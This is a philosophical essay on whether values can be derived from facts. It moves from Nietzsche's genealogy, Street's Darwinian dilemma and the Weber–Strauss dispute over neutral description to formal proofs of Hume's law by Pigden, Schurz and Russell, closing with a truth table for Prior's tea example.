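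In the book's second essay, Nietzsche warns historians not to assume that a practice began for the purpose it now serves. Such historians suppose that somebody invented punishment to punish, much as people once supposed that the hand came into existence for grasping. Nietzsche thinks the procedure is older than its present use. Whoever gains control of an existing custom gives it a new meaning, and the old one fades or disappears. He lists purposes punishment has served, such as making an offender harmless, compensating the victim and frightening other people. He says that "it is only that which has no history, which can be defined," so nobody can now state exactly why we punish.

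This is a difficulty for Aristotle, who derived the human good from the function of human beings. If a thing's function changes whenever somebody finds a new use for it, human beings may have no single natural function.

It also limits what Nietzsche can conclude from his first essay. Even if resentful slaves invented the love of one's neighbour as a form of revenge, a nurse who sits up all night with a dying stranger may be practising it for a purpose the slaves never had in mind.

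### Against reading morals into nature

Someone who rejects the morality of his neighbours may hope to find a better one in nature. Nietzsche attacks this hope in section 9 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where his target is the ancient Stoics and their rule that we should live "according to nature". His argument is a dilemma:

1. If "nature" means the world as a whole, it is wasteful, indifferent and without purpose or pity. Nobody could live like that, because to live is to prefer some things to others.
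2. If "nature" means life, the Stoics already live according to it and couldn't do anything else.
3. So the rule gives no guidance, and the Stoics must have got their morality from somewhere else.

Nietzsche thinks the Stoics got their morality from themselves. "Your pride wants to impose your morality, your ideal, on nature," he tells them. If the Stoics mean human nature, that includes greed and a fondness for gossip as well as reason. Someone who picks out reason as the part to live by has already decided what is best in us.

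Nietzsche also rejects the opposite step, from an ideal to a complaint about how people are. In *The Twilight of the Idols*, written in 1888, he mocks the moralist who looks at the great variety of human types and says that man ought to be different. This moralist, he says, just paints his own portrait on the wall and offers it as a model. Nietzsche thinks it is just as ridiculous to tell one particular person to change. He sees each person as a piece of fate, bound up with everything that has happened and will happen, so to want one person to be different is to want the whole world to be different.

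The remark about the portrait is a fair criticism of moralists who want everyone to resemble them. But if nobody can be other than he is, as the remark about fate implies, then neither could the priests of the *Genealogy*, and it makes little sense for Nietzsche to reproach them. Besides, a reproach can be one of the causes that change a person.

Later in *Twilight* Nietzsche says the writers closest to him are the Greek historian Thucydides and perhaps the Machiavelli of *The Prince*, because both were determined not to deceive themselves and looked for reason in reality, not in morality. *Nietzsche on Thucydidean Realism* (2015) describes Nietzsche as the first major writer to call Thucydides a realist. But seeing people as they are doesn't settle whom to admire. Nietzsche admired Cesare Borgia, Machiavelli's model prince, and in *Beyond Good and Evil* he says that moralists misunderstand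 such men when they look for something sick in them, because he thinks these men are the healthiest of all. He uses "healthy" as praise, so he, like the moralists, must have a standard.

### Where his own standard comes from

Nietzsche judges a morality by what it does for the highest human types. In the preface to the *Genealogy* he asks whether morality might be to blame if humanity never reached its greatest possible "power and splendour". Leiter points out that someone could reply "So much the better for morality!" Nietzsche would then have to explain why power and splendour matter.

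The philosopher Richard Schacht thinks Nietzsche can derive values from facts about life. On Schacht's reading, power is the real measure of value because life itself is will to power, a striving to grow and dominate. Nietzsche writes in a notebook that, if life is will to power, "there is nothing to life that has value, except the degree of power". Schacht calls life the only game in town and says that its nature sets the standard for everything in it. Leiter replies, in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, that all life also obeys the laws of physics, and nothing follows from this about what is valuable.

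Leiter then tries to rebuild the argument on the model of Mill's proof, with step 1 as an added premise that many philosophers find plausible:

1. Nothing is valuable for a person unless that person can care about it.
2. People can care about nothing except power.
3. Something is valuable for people.
4. So power, and nothing else, is valuable for people.

This argument is valid, but it doesn't derive a value from facts alone, because step 1 is a bridge premise and step 3 is already a value judgment. Step 2 is false, since people also care about their children and a good night's sleep. Leiter doubts that Nietzsche believed it. In his last books Nietzsche complains that liberal institutions undermine the will to power and that people decline where it is lacking, so he must have thought they could lack it. His most famous statement that the world is will to power "and nothing besides" comes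 from a passage he had discarded by the spring of 1887, according to Mazzino Montinari, the leading scholar of his notebooks. The remarks that make power an objective measure of value also appear only in his unpublished notebooks.

He did publish one similar inference. In the second essay he says that no injury or exploitation can be wrong in itself, because life essentially works by injuring and exploiting. At most, this shows that living things can't avoid doing some harm, such as treading on ants. People can still avoid other harms, such as kicking a dog.

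Schacht's reading also makes it hard to see what Nietzsche has against the slaves who imposed their values on their masters, since they were very successful if power is the measure. Stern finds a tension between Nietzsche's claim that Christian morality prevents life from reaching its goals and his claim that it promotes them. Katsafanas answers with a comparison to heroin, which gives some happiness at once but makes a fuller and more lasting happiness harder to reach. Christianity might similarly have given some people power while reducing how much power people can attain. But we can't check this until someone explains how to compare amounts of power, and whose power counts. Nietzsche writes in the second essay that it would be progress to sacrifice the mass of humanity to a single stronger species of man, while someone who wanted power for as many people as possible would call that a disaster.

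Leiter thinks that Nietzsche claimed no objective backing for his values and was an anti-realist about value, someone who denies that anything is good or bad independently of people's attitudes. Nietzsche writes in *The Gay Science* that nature is always "value-less" until someone gives it value, and that our taste is what now decides against Christianity. Leiter finds an argument for anti-realism in the way Nietzsche explains moral beliefs. If facts about a man's body and drives fully explain why he believes that pity is good, we don't need to suppose that pity really is good to explain anything. To conclude that there is no such fact, we must add that only facts which help to explain something are real, and a realist can reject that.

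If Leiter is right, Nietzsche's attack on morality amounts to a hypothetical requirement: if you want people like Goethe to exist, you shouldn't let them live by a morality of pity. This would explain why he calls the Christian account of the world false but doesn't speak of truth and falsity when he attacks Christian values. This reading fits his tone less well, because he doesn't write like a man reporting a preference. Leiter replies that he had to be forceful to wake gifted readers from two thousand years of moral tradition. Leiter's reading agrees best with the books Nietzsche published, though it leaves Nietzsche with nothing to say to readers who don't share his tastes.

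Paul Katsafanas looks for the standard in action itself. On his reading, every action aims at meeting and overcoming resistance, which is what Nietzsche means by power. Anyone who acts is therefore committed to valuing power, whatever else they want. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because of what acting is. Katsafanas can agree with Leiter that there are no objective moral facts and still insist that power has a special standing for anyone who acts. His view fits people who choose the harder route up a mountain better than it fits people who take the lift. He can't treat the second group as exceptions, because an aim that some actions lack would not bind everyone who acts.

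Stern also thinks that Nietzsche tells us to serve life's aim of power, but he finds no good argument in Nietzsche for why we ought to. The best one he can find is that we would otherwise be divided against ourselves, and he points out that some people might prefer to be divided. Katsafanas replies that Nietzsche has reasons for thinking division is bad. If Nietzsche does, those reasons are evaluative, and they don't follow just from the fact that we seek power.

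### What a genealogy can establish

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief or practice by its origin alone. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, which is no reason to doubt the structure. Many readers have thought Nietzsche commits this fallacy when he traces kindness to spite, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he seems to have known about it. He writes in *The Gay Science* that even if a morality grew out of an error, this would have no bearing on the question of its value. He also says in the preface to the *Genealogy* that he cared about what morality is worth, and that theories of its origin had been only one of many means to that question.

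The origin of a moral belief can still matter indirectly, by undermining someone's reason for holding it. The encyclopedia's example is an informant who turns out to be untrustworthy. What he told you may be true, but you no longer have a reason to believe it unless you can check it another way. Likewise, a woman who thinks humility is good because God commanded it loses her reason if she becomes convinced that resentful slaves made the command up. Learning this would not undermine her reason if she thought humility was good because she had worked for arrogant people.

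Rousseau's argument about docile slaves has the same form. If weak people would have praised meekness whether or not it was good, their praise isn't evidence that it is good. So a true genealogy can remove evidence for a value but can't show that the value is mistaken.

Nietzsche sometimes hopes for more from history, because he thinks the old motives survive. He says that people who pity a sufferer secretly enjoy being better off. If so, pity is less admirable than it looks. But to find out, we would have to study people who feel pity now, since history can only suggest what to look for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this criticism of pity seems to assume that cruelty is bad, which is part of the morality he is attacking.

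### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street uses an origin story with better evidence to argue against realism about value. This is the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires and judgments of approval.

Across very different cultures, people think they have reason to stay alive, help their relatives and return favours. Street explains this by natural selection, since creatures that felt drawn to attack their own young would have left few descendants. She doesn't claim that we inherit finished moral judgments. In her view, selection shaped more basic tendencies, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and these influenced the judgments people later made on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males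 often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would probably judge the killing of infants differently. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. Either this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or it led people towards them.
3. If there is no relation, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for most of our value judgments to be true.
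4. If it led people towards them, that is presumably because grasping those truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
5. But there is a simpler and clearer explanation. Valuing their children made our ancestors look after them, and this helped whether or not the judgment was true.
6. So a realist has to accept either that most of our value judgments are probably false or a poor scientific explanation.

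Street compares someone in the position described in step 3 to a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides decide his course. Her answer to the objection that people can correct their values by thinking about them is that we can only test some value judgments against others, and if selection has distorted them all, we have no reliable judgment to correct them with. She concludes that we should give up realism and accept that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, but not that nothing is valuable.

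Step 1 is a claim about biology, and we can't tell from biology alone when to give up a belief. Street also needs a premise about justification, roughly that we are no longer justified in holding a belief if we learn that its causes had nothing to do with its truth and we have no independent support for it. This premise is plausible, and it explains why we should stop relying on the untrustworthy informant. But it is a claim about what people ought to believe, so a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining what caused it, doesn't get a normative conclusion from facts alone.

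Street's argument may also apply beyond its target. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, describes the common response that if Street has refuted realism about reasons for action, she has also refuted realism about reasons for belief. What we have reason to believe would then depend on our attitudes too, which is much harder to accept. This would include our reasons to believe the premise about justification, so someone with different attitudes might have no reason to accept her argument.

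Realists have defended both options in step 2. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Other realists deny there would be any coincidence. Suppose survival is usually good. Creatures that value survival tend to leave more offspring, so selection gives them a true belief, even though its truth played no part. This explains why the belief matches the moral facts, but only to someone who already trusts the judgment that survival is good, and Street was asking whether we should trust such judgments.

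The realist can reply that nobody can check eyesight without using their eyes or somebody else's. But a biologist has to mention the leopards our ancestors saw to explain how good eyesight helped them, while she can explain how loving their children helped them without mentioning that children are worth loving. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the realism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon doesn't need selection to have tracked the truth, and so avoids Street's dilemma, but runs into another version of it.

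Even if Street is right, her argument doesn't help Nietzsche rank strength above pity. Selection presumably shaped both our admiration for powerful people and our concern for suffering ones, so her argument can't discredit only one of them. Nietzsche would have to show that pity has worse causes than the love of strength. His own method makes this awkward, because a reader could use it to attribute his praise of hardness to his lifelong poor health, much as he used it to explain Kant's praise of duty.

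## Weber, Strauss and whether conduct can be described neutrally (1917–1992)

Nietzsche explained other people's moralities and condemned them at the same time. Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology, thought scholars should keep explanation and condemnation separate. If he was right, a scholar can completely describe how people live without judging whether any of it is good.

### What Weber thought social science could do

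Weber made his case in a 1917 essay on "ethical neutrality", which appears in English in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. He asks investigators to separate establishing facts, including facts about what people value, from judging whether those facts are satisfactory. He denies that studying people's moral beliefs, with their causes and effects, could produce an ethics that tells us what to do. A historian can explain why the Chinese practised astronomy and how they reached their results without showing that the results were correct. Nobody doubts the multiplication table because Florentine bankers often made mistakes when dividing up fortunes.

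Social scientists can still say a lot about values. In one of Weber's examples, a researcher studies a syndicalist, a revolutionary who puts his faith in strikes. She can work out which basic values his demands rest on and what else those values commit him to. She can also tell him whether strikes are likely to succeed and what side effects they will have. If she shows that strikes provoke a backlash and leave workers weaker, he has a reason to stop, provided he wants to improve the workers' position. But he may be striking to keep a certain spirit alive and to prove to himself that it is genuine, in which case the strikes' failure doesn't show that he is wrong to strike. Weber's social science can therefore offer hypothetical requirements, much like Machiavelli's advice to a prince who wants to keep his state.

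Weber says the same about trends. Knowing where society is heading may change our choice of means, or convince us that our cause is hopeless, but it can't settle whether we should give the cause up. He also distrusts the word "adapted", because it makes survival sound like a merit. In the biological sense, he says, the few Indians who lived around Salt Lake were as well adapted as the many Mormons who came later. Weber thinks no scientific argument can dissuade someone who admires the Mormons for their numbers and achievements, or someone who loathes the way they got them and prefers the desert as it was.

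Weber argues that some basic values conflict, like "God" and the "Devil", and that no science can decide between them. Some Christians hold that we should act rightly and leave the consequences to God, while other people hold that we must answer for the consequences we can foresee. Weber thinks ethics itself can't settle which of them is right. He doesn't argue that values must be subjective because people disagree about them. He remarks that people may agree more readily that someone is a scoundrel than specialists agree on how to read a damaged inscription. According to Hammersley (2017), most social scientists now reject Weber's ideal of neutrality, largely because they misunderstand it.

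### Strauss and the word "cruel"

Leo Strauss (1899–1973), a German Jewish political philosopher who emigrated to the United States, answered Weber in *Natural Right and History* (1953), a book based on lectures he gave in Chicago in 1949. He uses "natural right" to mean a standard of justice that doesn't depend on any country's laws or ideals.

Strauss denies that the gap between "is" and "ought" is enough to justify a value-free social science. If we knew which ends were right, social scientists could use that knowledge to reach true value judgments about particular policies, even though we hadn't learned it by observing people. So Weber also needs the claim that nobody can know which ends are right. Strauss is right that Weber needs this claim, because Hume's law means only that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise, not that we have no moral premises we can trust. Weber's own comparison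 supports this, since we know that the bankers went wrong only because we can do the sums ourselves.

Strauss then argues that Weber's further claim leads to nihilism, because reason would have to treat every preference, "however evil, base, or insane", as being as legitimate as any other. This doesn't quite follow, because calling all preferences equally legitimate is a value judgment, and Weber's science makes none. Someone who has sided with God can still condemn the Devil, though on Weber's view he can't prove to the Devil's party that they are mistaken. *O Max Weber de Leo Strauss* (2023) argues that Strauss distorts Weber's social science by treating Weber as a philosopher. Even if Weber's claim does lead to nihilism, that doesn't show that he is wrong. Strauss himself warns that "a wish is not a fact", and that our need for natural right doesn't prove that there is any.

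In his best-known objection, Strauss imagines a social scientist who gives a strictly factual account of what people do in a concentration camp, and perhaps of their motives, but may not use the word "cruelty". Any reader who wasn't stupid would see that the actions were cruel, so the scientist would be deliberately suppressing something he knew. Strauss compares this to a children's game in which you lose if you say certain words.

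Strauss adds some cases from ordinary scholarship. He says a historian won't accept a blundering general's own account of his campaign. He also argues that Weber's remarks on how Puritanism harmed the arts are interesting only because a genuine religion had this effect, since nobody would care if a feeble superstition produced trash. These cases are less of a problem for Weber. The historian can judge the general by whether he achieved what he set out to do. The remarks on Puritanism show that we choose what to study partly because of what we value, as Weber himself says.

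The camp is a harder case. A report that counted the blows but left out that the guards enjoyed the prisoners' pain would be a worse description. But a neutral report could include that the guards knew the prisoners were suffering, could have stopped, and carried on because it amused them. It is hard to say what further fact the word "cruel" would add.

Weber also wouldn't have forbidden the word "cruel" as strictly as Strauss suggests. He thought the worst abuse was for teachers to push their own values by pretending to let "the facts speak for themselves". He allowed a writer to state a fact and an evaluation in the same sentence, as long as the writer didn't deceive readers about which was which. But "cruel" seems to describe and evaluate at once, so it is not obvious how a writer could show readers the difference.

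### Thick concepts

In a 1985 book, the English philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts of this kind "thick". Whether they apply depends on how the world is, and when they do, they often give someone a reason to act. A historian who writes that a regiment broke because its colonel was a coward both explains the defeat and criticizes the colonel. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts because they describe little of what a thing is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists Williams and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam among those who have used thick concepts to challenge the division between facts and values.

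In 1958 another English philosopher, Philippa Foot, used one to challenge the is-ought gap directly. Her argument, with its last step spelled out, runs like this:

1. He caused offence by showing a lack of respect.
2. So he was rude.
3. So he behaved badly, at least in one way.

Foot thought that nobody could consistently accept step 1 and deny step 2. If step 3 also follows, a description entails an evaluation. One reply, which the encyclopedia models on an argument by R. M. Hare, is to try the same steps on a word whose values many people reject:

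1. The dance was an overt sexual display.
2. So it was lewd.
3. So it was bad, at least in one way.

Many people would accept step 1 and reject step 3 without contradicting themselves. They might refuse to call the dance lewd at all, but Foot replied that a word can still apply when someone refuses to use it, just as a prune is still a prune when someone who dislikes the word insists on saying "dried plum".

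Her answer supports the move from step 1 to step 2, but only by making the move to step 3 doubtful. If "lewd" just means "overtly sexual", the dance was lewd but may have been all right. If "lewd" means "overtly sexual and bad for that reason", we can't tell that the dance was lewd just from knowing that it was overtly sexual. The same goes for "cruel". If it means taking pleasure in other people's pain, the guards were cruel, but we still need the premise that taking pleasure in other people's pain is bad. Almost everyone accepts that premise, which is probably why we don't notice we are using it.

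This answer assumes that we can divide the meaning of a thick word into a description and an evaluation. The philosopher John McDowell argued that we can't, at least if the description is supposed to settle what the word applies to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains his argument with the example of an outsider who tries to learn which acts people call "chaste" without grasping the sexual morality behind the word. If a neutral description settled this, she could learn the description and predict what people would say about new cases. McDowell thinks she couldn't, and concludes that there is no such description.

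If McDowell is right, this is a problem for Weber, who wants sociologists to describe moralities they don't share. But it wouldn't show that facts entail values, because lacking a neutral equivalent doesn't make a word any easier to derive from neutral facts. It also wouldn't show that sociologists must share a morality to describe it. Williams says that an anthropologist has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste", and she can do this without accepting it, just as an atheist can learn what believers will find blasphemous. Weber likewise thought that people could understand others' values while rejecting them.

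McDowell's argument doesn't rule out every way of dividing the concept, either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the evaluative part may help determine what the word applies to. If "chaste" means roughly "morally good in sexual matters", someone who doesn't know what counts as morally good can't predict how people will use the word, even though the concept has two parts.

### Nagel's two kinds of judgment

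Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, replied to Strauss in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Schliesser explains in *Ernest Nagel & Felix Oppenheim Respond to Leo Strauss* that Nagel distinguished two senses of "value judgment". A person makes a characterizing judgment when estimating how far something fits a recognized type, and an appraising judgment when approving or disapproving of it in light of some ideal. A vet who says that a dog is badly anaemic is comparing its blood with a standard. She makes a further judgment if she says that anaemia is a bad thing for a dog to have. A sociologist can say that one camp was crueller than another without deciding whether cruelty is wrong.

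Nagel grants that many statements that look purely factual contain value judgments, and that separating the factual part from the evaluative part is often difficult and usually inconvenient. He claims only that it can be done, which is plainly true for words like "anaemic".

It is harder to apply where people disagree about the standard itself. To say how well the smoker at the shop counter is doing, a researcher has to decide whether his enjoyment counts for more than his life expectancy, which is already an appraisal. Schliesser thinks the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in a 2018 paper on the science of well-being, stated the case against Nagel better than he could himself. Nagel could reply that the researcher should name her standard and report only that the man does badly by the standard of life expectancy. Her report would then be neutral, but we could no longer learn from it how well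 he is doing.

The political philosopher Felix Oppenheim based a programme on Nagel's distinction. He wanted to give political terms such as "equality" purely descriptive definitions, so that people with different politics could use them to communicate. He regarded these definitions as stipulations, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. A definition that is easy to apply may leave out what people cared about. A study that defines cruelty as the number of beatings a week will miss a guard who never hits anyone but reads the prisoners' letters aloud to mock them. So Strauss is right that avoiding evaluative language can make a description worse, and we may need some sense of why cruelty matters to notice what is missing. But once we have noticed it, we can add it in neutral terms.

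### Strauss's three waves

Strauss also wanted to explain how Western thinkers came to doubt that anyone can know right from wrong. His essay *The Three Waves of Modernity* (1975) begins with the ancient philosophers, who held that nature sets a goal for human beings and that the best state is the one that most helps its citizens to be virtuous. They thought such a state was possible but would take luck to bring about.

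The first wave began with Machiavelli, who started from how people actually live. Strauss writes that he and Hobbes brought "the ought nearer to the is by lowering the ought". They limited the aims of politics to what most people already want, such as safety, and hoped to secure it through well-designed institutions instead of luck or good character. A gap remained, because even Hobbes allowed people to appeal from the established order to a natural law.

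Rousseau began the second wave. His natural man lacked even reason and could give very little guidance, so Rousseau replaced nature with the general will as the guide. On Strauss's reading, the general will can't go wrong because it makes people put their wishes into the form of a law. A man who doesn't want to pay taxes has to propose abolishing them for everyone, and then he sees that his wish was foolish. This works less well when the general law would still benefit the person proposing it, as when a rich man proposes abolishing inheritance tax. Kant turned the idea into a general test of morality, by which a principle is good if it could serve as a law for everyone. He no longer needed to mention human nature, so the "ought" had no basis in the "is".

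In the third wave, Nietzsche concluded that human beings had created all ideals, including those said to rest on nature, God or reason. Strauss thinks this left a difficulty for Nietzsche, who believed that some people rank above others by nature but could no longer treat nature as an authority. Nietzsche therefore had to will the ranking himself.

Pippin (1992), in *The Modern World of Leo Strauss*, objects mainly to Strauss's account of the second wave. Strauss recognized that Rousseau's natural man was no model for anyone and called it absurd to look for a standard there. Yet he concludes that, for Rousseau, the good life comes as close as possible to the state of nature. Pippin thinks this may fit Rousseau the solitary walker but not Rousseau the theorist of citizenship, whose great worry was dependence. In society, people want what others have taught them to want, so even a powerful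 desire may not be their own. Savages are not truly independent either, because they are only isolated and ignorant of one another.

Kant, Fichte and Hegel developed this worry into a theory of freedom. They held that a principle binds me only if I impose it on myself, for reasons that would apply equally to any rational agent, so a natural inclination to do something is not by itself a reason to do it. This gave them an argument for giving up nature as a standard, and Pippin complains that Strauss hardly gives their alternative a chance. Strauss assumes that anyone who gives up a natural standard will sooner or later end in nihilism.

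Strauss does object to the alternative. He thinks that freedom is only a condition of virtue, and that respecting people for their ability to choose doesn't show what is worth choosing. Pippin admits that it is disputed how freedom could be a good in itself. But these objections would be just as strong if Nietzsche had never written, so the history does not strengthen them.

The history also can't show a decline. Peace and fair laws are a lower aim than virtue only if virtue matters more, and Hobbes would have denied that politics ought to aim at virtue. Pippin notes that, from the modern point of view, thinkers after Machiavelli aimed higher, especially compared with feudal and papal politics. To call the change a decline, Strauss needs a separate argument that the ancient standard was correct. Pippin finds that Strauss never defends natural right in his own voice.

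Strauss came close to admitting this. In the Chicago lectures he says natural right in its classic form depends on the belief that all natural beings have natural ends, a belief that modern science has destroyed for all practical purposes. He thinks nobody can adequately solve the problem of natural right without dealing with this, and he doesn't claim to have done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leo Strauss* says that in the book he asks whether we can return to nature as a standard but doesn't answer.

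Still, each wave may have led to the next. If this means only that Rousseau influenced Kant and that both helped prepare the way for Nietzsche, it doesn't show whether any of them was right. If it means that modern assumptions logically imply nihilism, then anyone who rejects nihilism has to give up at least one of those assumptions. That would be an important result, but Strauss would have to prove the implication by examining the assumptions, and he would still need a reason to reject nihilism. He would also have to deal with Hume, whom Pippin says he neglects.

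Strauss says that liberal democracy and communism grew out of the first two waves and fascism out of the third, though he holds Nietzsche no more responsible for fascism than Rousseau was for the Jacobins, the radicals of the French Revolution. He doesn't think we can simply go back to Locke or Rousseau, because we can't forget Nietzsche's criticism of reason. Yet he calls it "obvious enough" that liberal democracy is better than communism, and says that liberal democracy draws powerful support from the premodern tradition of the West. His history of the waves doesn't justify this judgment, since it gives both systems the same origins. And if the premodern support is the idea that human beings have a natural end, it depends on a belief that he says modern science has destroyed.

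## Prior's counterexamples and the proofs of Hume's law (1960–2025)

Philippa Foot's argument that a disrespectful man has behaved badly depends on what "rude" means. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that facts can entail an "ought" through the logic of "or" and "not" alone. He was attacking Hume's law, which he had defended in a 1949 book.

### Prior's dilemma

Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, a 2023 book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, sets out Prior's best-known example as a pair of arguments. The tea argument goes:

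1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. The shooting argument uses the same either-or statement as a premise:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

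This argument is valid too, because ruling out one half of an either-or statement leaves the other half. If the either-or statement is normative, the tea argument derives a normative conclusion from a fact about tea. If it is not normative, the shooting argument derives a normative conclusion from two premises that are not normative. Either way, Hume's law seems to be false.

Nobody could use these arguments to find out what to do. Someone who believes the either-or statement only because tea is common will stop believing it on learning that tea is not common, and so will never reach the conclusion about New Zealanders. But even useless counterexamples make the law false as stated. Pigden credits Alasdair MacIntyre with the point that rewording the law to avoid the known counterexamples isn't enough, because new ones may turn up, so the reworded law needs independent support. Logicians have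 therefore looked for a version they can prove.

### Swapping the moral words

Pigden's own proof, published in 1989, starts from a parody. "Tea-drinking is common in England, so either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" is just as valid as the tea argument, but nobody would say it derives a conclusion about hedgehogs from a fact about tea. We can replace the words after "or" with anything grammatical and the argument will still be valid. The shooting argument is different, because if we change the premise to say that New Zealanders are hedgehogs, it no longer follows that anyone ought to shoot them.

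Pigden proves that this holds generally. If a non-logical term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other term of the same grammatical type. The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose the tea argument is valid, but replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" makes it invalid.
2. Then there is some way of interpreting the words on which the premise is true and the conclusion about hedgehogs is false.
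3. "Ought to be shot" doesn't appear in the premise, so we can reinterpret it to mean "are hedgehogs" and leave the premise true.
4. On that interpretation the original conclusion is false, so the tea argument was not valid after all, which contradicts step 1.

Another of Prior's examples is harder to answer. Its premise is that undertakers are church officers, and its conclusion is that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Prior noticed that replacing only one "ought to be reverent" makes the argument invalid, and he thought this set the example apart. Pigden replies that we should replace both. The argument then stays valid even with an arbitrary predicate such as "are hedgehogs", since undertakers are church officers and must be hedgehogs if church officers are.

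The proof works only if we are free to reinterpret "ought", as we are with ordinary terms like "hedgehog" but not with logical words like "or". Deontic logic, which gives special rules for "ought" and "permitted", treats "ought" as a logical word too, and many systems include the rule that whatever ought to be the case is possible. Pigden denies that such rules belong to logic. Martin Luther thought that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary and that some of those acts are nevertheless forbidden. Luther may have been wrong, but Pigden finds it absurd to say that he contradicted himself.

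Gerhard Schurz found a version of Hume's law that allows for deontic logic. According to Pigden's review of Schurz's 1997 book, *The Is-Ought Problem*, Schurz keeps the "ought" in the conclusion and replaces what stands inside it. If tea-drinking is common, it follows that either tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is just as valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "ought *not* to be shot", so the content of the "ought" doesn't matter to its validity. Schurz proves, for a very wide range of deontic logics, that premises containing no "ought" never yield an "ought" whose content does matter to the validity of the inference.

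Schurz's proof excludes logics with a built-in bridge principle, such as "ought implies can". When he adds that principle, some duties follow from facts, but only from facts that imply people carry those duties out. He also has to begin with a list of normative words, which is a drawback because the two sides are often arguing about whether a word belongs on that list.

Toomas Karmo suggested in 1988 that whether the either-or statement is ethical depends on the facts. Humberstone explains in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) that Karmo asks whether changing the correct ethical standard would change the statement's truth value. If tea-drinking is common, the statement is true on any standard, so it is not ethical. If tea-drinking is rare, the statement is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, so it is ethical. On this view, if the premises of either of Prior's arguments are all true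 and non-ethical, its conclusion cannot be ethical. Maitzen reports in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (1998) Karmo's general claim that no sound argument (a valid argument with true premises) can have only non-ethical premises and an ethical conclusion.

Maitzen objects that it is odd if a survey of English tea-drinking could settle whether a statement belongs to ethics, and adds that Pigden and Schurz seem to beg the question by letting a statement's status depend on the argument it appears in. This is a fair complaint about their use of the word "moral". But their results about replacement hold whatever we call the either-or statement, and those results are enough to explain why Prior's arguments are useless.

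### Fragile sentences

In *Barriers to Implication* (2010), Greg Restall and Gillian Russell tried to define normative sentences using models rather than a list of words. Each model has a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. One world is marked as actual, and some as morally satisfactory, or ideal. "It ought to be that A" is true if A holds in every ideal world, and "A is permissible" is true if A holds in at least one.

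They counted a sentence as descriptive if changing which worlds are ideal never makes it false. They counted it as normative if it is fragile, meaning that whenever it is true, we can make it false by changing which worlds are ideal or by adding worlds. Prior's either-or statement is neither. When tea-drinking is rare, a change of ideals can make the statement false, so it isn't descriptive. When tea-drinking is common, no change of ideals can make it false, so it isn't normative either. Their law therefore doesn't apply to the statement, which resolves Prior's dilemma.

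Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, raises two problems. The smaller one is a new counterexample. If A is necessary, it holds in every world, including every ideal world, so A ought to be the case. By Restall and Russell's definitions, the premise is descriptive and the conclusion is normative. They could reply that their formal language for Hume's law has no word for "necessary", but they would still need a proof for a language that does.

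Vranas thinks the other problem is more serious. In standard logic, "every citizen ought to vote" means that each person either is not a citizen or ought to vote. It therefore has the same structure as Prior's statement and isn't normative on their definition. But a law against deriving an "ought" from an "is" should cover a principle like that. The principle does follow from "nobody is a citizen", but so does "every citizen ought to murder", and Vranas recommends looking for a law that sets such empty inferences aside.

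### Russell's theorem

Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law* (2021), keeps the possible worlds but changes the definition. A sentence is now normative if there is *at least one* model in which it is true and in which changing only the ideal worlds would make it false. Otherwise it is descriptive. "Every citizen ought to vote" becomes normative, as it should, and so does Prior's either-or statement. "Either you ought to pay or it is not the case that you ought to pay" is descriptive, although it contains "ought", because it is true whatever the ideals are. Every sentence is one or the other, so Russell can't escape Prior by calling some sentences mixed. She escapes by adding an exception to the law:

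> Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion stays true in every model of the premises, however we change which worlds are ideal.

A model of the premises is one in which they are all true. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and changing the ideal worlds gives a model in which the conclusion is false.
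2. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the change.
3. So there is a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
4. So the premises don't entail the conclusion.

A model with two worlds illustrates this. In World 1, tea-drinking is common in England and New Zealanders are alive and well. In World 2, tea-drinking is rare and somebody has shot all the New Zealanders. Either world could be the actual one, and the ideal worlds could be World 1, World 2 or both. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true only if World 2 is the sole ideal world.

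| Actual world | Ideal worlds | Tea-drinking is common | All New Zealanders ought to be shot | Either the one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | False | True |
| 1 | 2 | True | True | True |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | True | False | True |
| 2 | 1 | False | False | False |
| 2 | 2 | False | True | True |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | False | False | False |

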